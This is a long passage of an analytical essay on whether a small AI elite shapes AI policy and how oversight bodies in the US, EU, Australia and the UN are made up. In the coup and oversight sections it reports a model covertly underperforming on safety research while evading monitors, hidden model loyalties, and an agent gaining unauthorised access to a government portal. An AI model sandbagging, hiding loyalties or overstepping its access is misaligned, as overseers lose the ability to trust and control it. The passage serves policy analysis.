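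A similar episode in May is better documented. Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity a few hours before the ceremony. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had all spoken with him since the previous evening. Trump confirmed the postponement publicly, saying "I didn't like certain aspects of it" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. But one of Axios's sources attributed the delay mainly to Trump's own dislike of regulation. Both cases do show that a few executives could put their objections to the president personally, after officials had spent weeks on a proposal. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg went on to draft the voluntary accord that Trump and several AI companies agreed to in September.

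### Do affluent Americans get the policies they want?

Political scientists have tried to measure how far wealth shapes policy in general. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among Americans at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and scored the positions of major interest groups. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

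The preferences of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. But when Gilens and Page put them in one statistical model with the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, the estimated influence of middle-income people fell almost to zero. The model estimates how much the probability of a policy being adopted rises as a group's support goes from its lowest level to its highest. The increase was 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income people. Proposals favoured by a fifth of affluent people became policy about 18% of the time, compared with 45% for proposals favoured by four-fifths of them.

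Critics pointed out that the middle-income and affluent groups usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%, a difference of about eleven questions over two decades. It is also hard to separate two groups' influence statistically when their opinions are so closely correlated.

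Gilens and Page reply that ordinary people who win only when the affluent agree with them have no power of their own. That is a reasonable point about power, but the critics are more convincing on how much it changes policy. Neither side's results carry over easily to AI. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, which describes a well-paid professional couple, not a billionaire like Zuckerberg. The finding on interest groups is more relevant because AI companies act as an interest group, and the agreement between middle-income and affluent voters does not weaken that finding.

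### What experts and the public want

Experts' privileged access would do less harm if experts and the public wanted the same AI policy. An April 2025 Pew Research Center report compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 US-based experts, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The surveys ran from August to October 2024, so the answers predate most of the systems now in use.

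| Pew's question, in brief | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Worried more that government won't go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Worried more that government will go too far | 28% | 21% |

Experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public, but the two groups give nearly the same answers about regulation. This weakens the complaint that an expert regulator would inevitably be too lenient, but doesn't remove it, because people who give the same answer about whether regulation will go "far enough" may want very different rules. Most of Pew's experts were also not members of the AI elite. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly,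 compared with 39% of those at private companies, so policymakers who take their advice from company staff will hear from the more trusting group.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping AI rules and developing AI faster. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a poll in which 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. Gallup's result is more informative because its question mentioned a downside of regulation. The question Fortune reported was only about models that pose a threat, and few people would want a dangerous model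 released.

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress. This is only a rough indication of voters' views on AI regulation, because a voter can oppose a data centre over electricity bills and have no opinion on whether frontier models need a licence.

### Government pressure and rival companies

President Trump's treatment of Anthropic, including threats of criminal consequences, is the clearest evidence against any simple claim that AI companies run the government. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to hand over information on how their companion chatbots affect children. Companies have to answer such an inquiry even though they are not accused of breaking the law. Hess reports that the White House was also considering a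 ban on Chinese open models despite protests from Nvidia, whose chief executive had as much access to Trump as almost anyone in the industry.

The government can coerce an AI company without giving the public control over it. Trump was punishing Anthropic for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that many voters might have wanted to keep. A president who can threaten one company and take policy advice from another by phone has wide personal discretion, which gives companies a strong incentive to seek his favor.

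The companies are also divided. OpenAI supported the May order that Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop, according to Semafor. The Decoder reports that other firms wanted to shorten the order's 90-day review period to 14 days. The three executives who opposed the summer plan argued that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their argument had some merit, although all three ran companies that stood to lose influence under the plan.

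Because of these divisions, officials can hear more than one view and no single company can dictate policy. But the divisions protect the public only on questions where the companies disagree. In early September the White House was choosing between two schemes that industry would have run itself, the FINRA-style body and a voluntary system that Sacks had proposed, modelled on Hollywood's film ratings.

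## Could more capable AI make the concentration lasting?

Some checks on AI companies still work. Voters defeated many of the candidates the industry funded in 2026, Trump cut Anthropic off from federal agencies, and the leading model can change within weeks. Several researchers argue that more capable AI would permanently weaken such checks.

Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, fear an outcome in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order then sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The paper defines power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Today's market shares and lobbying budgets bear only on how a group might gain power, so an argument that the concentration would last also has to explain why everyone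 else couldn't undo it.

### If rulers and owners stop needing people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) make overlapping arguments, roughly as follows.

1. Governments and companies treat ordinary people fairly well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders.
2. AI will become able to do nearly all of that work better or more cheaply.
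3. Companies and states that keep humans in these jobs will lose to rivals that don't, so most will switch.
4. After the switch, spending on people will bring little return, and people will have nothing left to withhold.
5. Elections and laws won't protect people for long without those incentives behind them.

This could happen without anyone plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues even doubt that human owners would stay in charge, because AI systems might work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

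The nearest real test is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or minerals and needs little tax from its citizens. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. That is a poor example, since the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames war and misrule. They take a better one from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI output, is therefore wrong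 to say that most Omanis live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's spent the money because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could end that fear. Norway's citizens benefited from oil for a different reason. Their country was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that losing economic leverage is most dangerous for people who already lack political power. Oil states are only an analogy for AI, though, because even they need human soldiers and clerks.

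It is less certain that AI will replace most workers than that it will be able to replace them. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Yet only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

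The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted a gap like this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that a new capability changes the economy only after companies build products around it and organisations rearrange their work, which can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. If AI follows the same pattern, people will keep their leverage for much longer, though a delay doesn't refute the argument that they could eventually lose it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

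Pay figures don't settle the question either. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that a narrower measure, employee pay and benefits, fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. That is consistent with a slow shift of income towards owners, but a country that spends about half its income on employees clearly still needs them.

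The claim about elections is the weakest of the five. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the obvious objection that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people seldom work and never fight in wars, yet politicians in rich democracies still court them, which shows that votes can give people political influence without their labour.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, answered a version of this objection in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote. In Hadshar's scenario, parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates the technology companies like, and the candidates compete over who will hand out the most money. Voters get richer while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This would work only if journalists, courts and opposition parties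 missed what was happening or failed to act on it. Hadshar thinks they might, because events would move too fast for anyone to follow without AI to filter the news. The argument therefore depends on people losing reliable information as well as their jobs.

Automation would also leave some checks on companies in place. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists consumer choice, strikes, reputational pressure and lawsuits as ways for people to restrain companies. Strikes achieve nothing if AI does the work, and boycotts achieve little if the boycotters have no money. But people without jobs can still sue, provided the courts remain independent.

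### Seizing power with loyal AI

A coup usually needs many accomplices, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and planners, and a few people can make those systems obey them instead of the law, they could take over a government with almost no help from anyone else.

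*Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes several ways to get that obedience. A military might openly build its AI systems to follow the head of state. A developer might give a model a secret loyalty, which the model could pass on to later models it helped build. An attacker with much better AI than everyone else might hack into a country's military systems.

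Some evidence suggests that a developer can overlook hidden behaviour in its own model. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. But OpenAI linked the behaviour to the model's ethical doubts, so anyone planning to use AI in a coup would also have to worry that similar doubts might lead a model to underperform.

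States control armies, police and courts, which should make a coup by an AI company very difficult. 80,000 Hours concedes that mature democracies almost never have coups. Drago and Laine are unsure whether automated armies would make coups easier. With automation, fewer people would have to go along with an order, but software can enforce permissions more strictly than military custom does. For example, it could block a drone fleet from firing inside the country unless two separate offices approved.

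None of this helps if the head of government is the one seizing power. A regulator that answered only to the president would offer little protection in that case, and a company might be one of the few remaining checks, as Anthropic was when it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily models help users shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies forbid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Those policies are useful, but Anthropic can change them. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI labs may make a coup by a lab less likely but abuse by officials more likely.

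A group that seized one government would still face the others. Hadshar pointed out that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a regime that dominated the whole world would have no such rivals. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world between them. Even now, rivals don't always bring down a regime. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, next to a far richer democracy.

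A dictator's death has often given a country a chance to change course, and advanced AI could remove that chance. Forethought's *AGI and lock in* argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), could preserve a detailed set of goals far into the future and run institutions that enforce them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes AGI-enforced institutions as fairly likely within our lifetimes. This is the most direct argument that concentrated power could become permanent, but it has the least evidence because nobody has built such an institution.

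### A lead that compounds

A country might also come to dominate by growing faster than everyone else, without breaking any law. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and describes its conclusions as speculative.

Ordinary growth is exponential, meaning an economy grows by the same percentage every year. If two economies of size 1.1 and 1 both grow at 3% a year, after fifty years they will have reached about 4.8 and 4.4, and the larger will still be 10% bigger.

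Now suppose that bigger economies grow faster. In the simplest version, output *Y* increases at a rate of *Y*², so an economy of size 1 starts out growing at 100% per unit of time and an economy of size 1.1 at 110%. From a starting size *Y*₀, output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *Y*₀*t*)

At time 0.9, the smaller economy has reached 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the larger has reached 1.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 110.

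| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite at about time 0.91, so it could describe a real economy only for a while.

Forethought's argument depends on the assumption that each economy's growth rate rises with its own output. Forethought expects this because output could buy more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more of them, whereas human workers don't multiply that way. But it acknowledges that recent growth has been roughly exponential and that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up much. There is no sign of a take-off yet. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its recent range, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics'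 *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026).

An early lead can widen greatly, as Britain's did after the Industrial Revolution. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* puts income per person in Britain at about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and 25 times today. But a steady difference of about 0.7 percentage points in annual growth would widen the gap by the same amount, so Britain's lead over Mali is not evidence for the *Y*² formula.

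The assumption also leaves out trade. If the two economies trade freely, the growth of each may depend on their combined output. Both would then grow at the same rate, and the ratio would stay at 1.1. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks an AI lead could raise that share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's gains during industrialisation. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

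Copying by other countries is a more serious obstacle to a lasting lead. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the last century by adopting technology that already existed, and today's best Chinese models trail the frontier by only months. Forethought also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad. A German manufacturer could then use American AI to build robots in German factories, and if the AI companies undercut one another, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

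A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong thought this overrated copying, because once AI systems did all the research, no human would know the secrets and spies couldn't get near them. That may be right about research, but a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart to copy its design.

The objections can sound more united than they are because "diffusion" refers to both adoption by businesses and spread between countries. Slow adoption by businesses, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would let workers keep their leverage. Slow spread between countries would help the leader stay ahead. Someone who expects both to be slow can answer Drago and Laine but loses the best answer to Forethought.

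A dominant country also would not have to be an oligarchy. The growth argument applies to the AI elite only if a few people own most of the new output or control the government that taxes it. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds that outcome "strikingly plausible". Who would receive the gains from automation is a hard question, according to *How to Count AIs*, and the answer depends partly on whether several AI companies keep competing.

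### How 272 experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before revising their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all of them.

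Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each of these risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took further precautions and then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

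| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation without new precautions runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so its exact rank means little. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it.

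The 18% covers a broader risk than extreme concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it. The experts rated any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that increases inequality, and a catastrophe could mean authoritarian lock-in, more than a million deaths, or a loss of over $100 billion. A loss of that size can happen without anyone becoming permanently powerless. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that many specialists rank concentrated power alongside cyberattacks and weapons, but weak evidence for any particular probability.

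Concentration isn't catastrophic by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts catastrophe must also explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. Drago and Laine's best case resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position or affect the wider world. Kulveit and colleagues consider even a prosperous future like that an enormous loss if people can no longer steer it. Readers who care mainly about living standards may disagree, and forecasts can't settle that disagreement because it is about values.

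### How soon the public would need oversight

If the main danger is that people lose their leverage, public oversight has to be working before governments come to depend on AI companies for revenue and on AI systems for security. Norway's institutions were ready before the oil money arrived. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022, and treating a large rise as a warning. That warning would be imperfect, because Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and remains a healthy democracy.

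Forecasts of when AI could do most work vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, and the same chance of every occupation being automated by 2116. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. If Erdil is right, governments have time to pass ordinary laws and correct their mistakes, but not enough to leave the matter to the next generation.

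Protection against AI-enabled coups has to be in place before armed forces and government agencies give AI systems real authority, so it can't wait for mass unemployment. The Pentagon has been buying frontier models since 2025. Inspectors would need to see whose orders those systems follow, and they could not learn that from a public consultation held after deployment.

Governments would have the least time to wait if the growth argument is right. In the worked example, the larger economy is less than twice the size of the smaller at time 0.8 but eleven times its size at 0.9. A government that waited for proof of runaway growth would probably act too late. National regulators couldn't do much anyway, because voters in the leading country might be happy to stay ahead. Other countries would need an agreement to share access or income, and they would have the best chance of getting one before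 anyone knew who would win.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that such power-sharing agreements are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically, because institutions keep to their own schedules even in an emergency. The paper's example is the FDA, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because its rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

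Acting early is also risky. The people with the most influence over AI today would help design any regulator created now, and it might serve their interests. If power does become harder to dislodge, such a regulator will also be harder to replace.

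## Who sits on the bodies that set AI rules now?

Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that each will hire an outside safety auditor of its own choosing by 31 December 2026. Much of the oversight of frontier AI in the United States works this way, because Congress has passed no law on it. The main exceptions are state laws, such as California's, and the European Union's AI Act, which also covers American companies that sell in Europe.

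| Body | Who chooses its members, and who they are | Who pays | What it can compel | What it publishes | Place for ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | The president; senior officials | Taxpayers | Nothing | Companies' commitments and deadlines | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (US, planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; members undecided | Probably AI companies | Undecided | Undecided | None announced |
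| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies; technical specialists | Varies | Nothing beyond the agreed access | Reports, after redactions | None |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission; officials | Taxpayers | Documents, tests, withdrawal of a model | Guidance and codes of practice | Public consultations |
| AI safety regulator (Australia, planned) | Undecided | Probably taxpayers | Incident reports, independent tests | Undecided | Undecided |
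| Scientific panel (UN) | General Assembly; 40 experts | Mainly UN members | Nothing | A yearly report | None |

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the White House published an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord between Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

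The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Under the terms reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of December. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

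The Force's leaders are all government officials. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who joined the Pentagon to oversee its technology research; Scott Kupor, who spent about fifteen years at Andreessen Horowitz; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Voters can influence them only indirectly, through the president.

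Companies differ in who chooses the directors who will carry out the board reviews. Stock exchange rules generally count directors as independent if they don't work for the company or have close business ties to it, even if a controlling shareholder chose them. Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted the accord, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can choose the directors who will check whether Meta keeps to it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect most of the board.

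Voluntary promises still have some force. Journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is, and a company that lied about it might face a case for deceiving consumers. Trump's treatment of Anthropic also shows that he will punish an AI company that displeases him. But his displeasure may have little to do with the quality of a company's audit.

### A standards body run by the developers

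In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, with the government supervising the industry's work. After the White House order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. They hope to launch the body by early 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has said how it would enforce these standards. The six companies in the accord must also hire auditors before there is an authority to certify them.

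Hassabis wanted industry to pay for a practical reason. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that the body would need substantial funds to attract the best technical staff and buy computing capacity for large-scale tests. Industry funding doesn't automatically give companies control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, but those companies can't choose its commissioners or refuse to pay.

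The new plan drops the parts of FINRA that restrain its members most. Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. Under the new plan, an AI company could ignore the Standards Authority or leave it after an unwelcome ruling. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX seem especially likely to stay out, since their chief executives opposed the version with federal backing.

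Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write the rules and whom they would serve. Cohere competes with all three founders, so it has its own interest in who writes them. The complaint is still plausible, because the three founders would decide which tests to require, and a $10 million test is a small expense for Google but a serious one for a company of Cohere's size.

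### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning published a month after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

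Under this arrangement, an outside evaluator working on site can examine a model while the company is still training it, ask engineers what went wrong, and notice if the version in the safety report differs from the one in use.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. METR's position is less secure, because Anthropic invited it and could end the agreement, whereas bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them. But METR can tell the public what it found, while bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential by law.

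The companies also have very few evaluators to choose from. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded before joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic was an early investor in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI. A regulator choosing the evaluators would probably ask about both links, though neither shows that anyone would be lenient toward a developer.

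In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that Congress should require every company to have them.

### Three proposals in Congress

Each of the three leading proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

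| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model first | Models must meet federal safety standards |
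| Stage in December 2026 | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release, which makes them much more like bank examiners than METR's staff are. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The act's main weakness is that most of it would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

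The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would leave most of the checking to private organisations. Each of the largest developers would write its own safety framework. A verification organisation with a federal licence would judge whether following the framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and an outside auditor would then certify that the developer was following it. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports this design because it uses the expertise and capacity of industry specialists and can adapt as models change. The Commerce Department would set the criteria for licences and step in only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

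That division of labour leaves private specialists with more than technical judgements, because what counts as "adequately" depends partly on how much risk people should have to bear. Unless Commerce decided that in its licensing criteria, the verification organisations would decide it, and developers might prefer the most lenient ones. The July bill had a partial safeguard against this, requiring the Government Accountability Office to check auditors' independence every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong.

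The official in charge would have been an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary could appoint alone. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the president nominates every other under secretary of commerce and the Senate confirms them. The post attributes the difference to a drafting mistake, since an earlier draft had given the same duties to a lower-ranking director. The mistake is easy to correct, but it matters because the public's elected representatives would have had no vote on the country's chief AI regulator.

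Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department creates another conflict of interest, because the department exists largely to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it put promotion ahead of regulation, and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

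Ordinary people had small roles in the July bill. They could comment on proposed rules, look up companies in a public registry, report incidents and read developers' transparency reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that companies could redact those reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation would cost at most $365 million, about what Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in every nine hours in 2024.

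None of the proposals will become law soon. Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", could veto anything they pass.

### The European Union

The European Commission already has most of the powers these bills would create. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and seek their withdrawal from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% of 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion.

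Three groups advise the Commission and national governments on the AI Act. The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states. The scientific panel has up to 60 experts, selected by the Commission, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the AI Office if it thinks a model poses a serious risk across Europe. The advisory forum includes companies, start-ups, universities and civil society groups, and the law requires the Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests when choosing members.

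The forum comes closest to representing the wider public, but it can only give advice, and its members need recognised expertise in AI. A patients' group might get a seat, but a patient who has neither an organisation nor a technical background would not.

Companies have a bigger role in writing the technical standards. The AI Act requires, in general terms, that "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, be accurate and manage risks. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, works out what that means in practice. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to obey the corresponding part of the law.

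In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups. The count doesn't show how anyone voted, and people who build hiring software know more than most about how to measure its mistakes. But the committee also has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and the people who would be turned down for jobs are barely present. Seats on such committees are free in principle, but members need an employer who will pay for years of meetings.

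These standards mostly cover particular uses of AI. For frontier models, the Commission relies on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must follow the underlying law either way.

### Australia and the United Nations

Australia plans to create a regulator for frontier AI developers because of an incident in June 2026. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and announced the regulator on 10 November, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*.

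Developers would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, submit models to independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and update their practices as standards change. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. It hasn't yet said who would run the regulator or how large the penalties would be, so Australians still have time to ask for a public role in the regulator.

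The United Nations has distributed its seats more widely than any other body in this section, but the people who hold them have no power over companies. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whom the Secretary-General proposed after an open call for applications. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Each year the panel summarises research in a report that must be relevant to policy but may not recommend policies.

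The UN's scientific panel on AI has forty experts from dozens of countries. They reflect the world's range of nationalities, but they are much more educated than most people. The General Assembly appointed them with one vote per country, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, had as much say as India. Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Campaigners want to open the Dialogue to citizen deliberation.

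### The case for insiders

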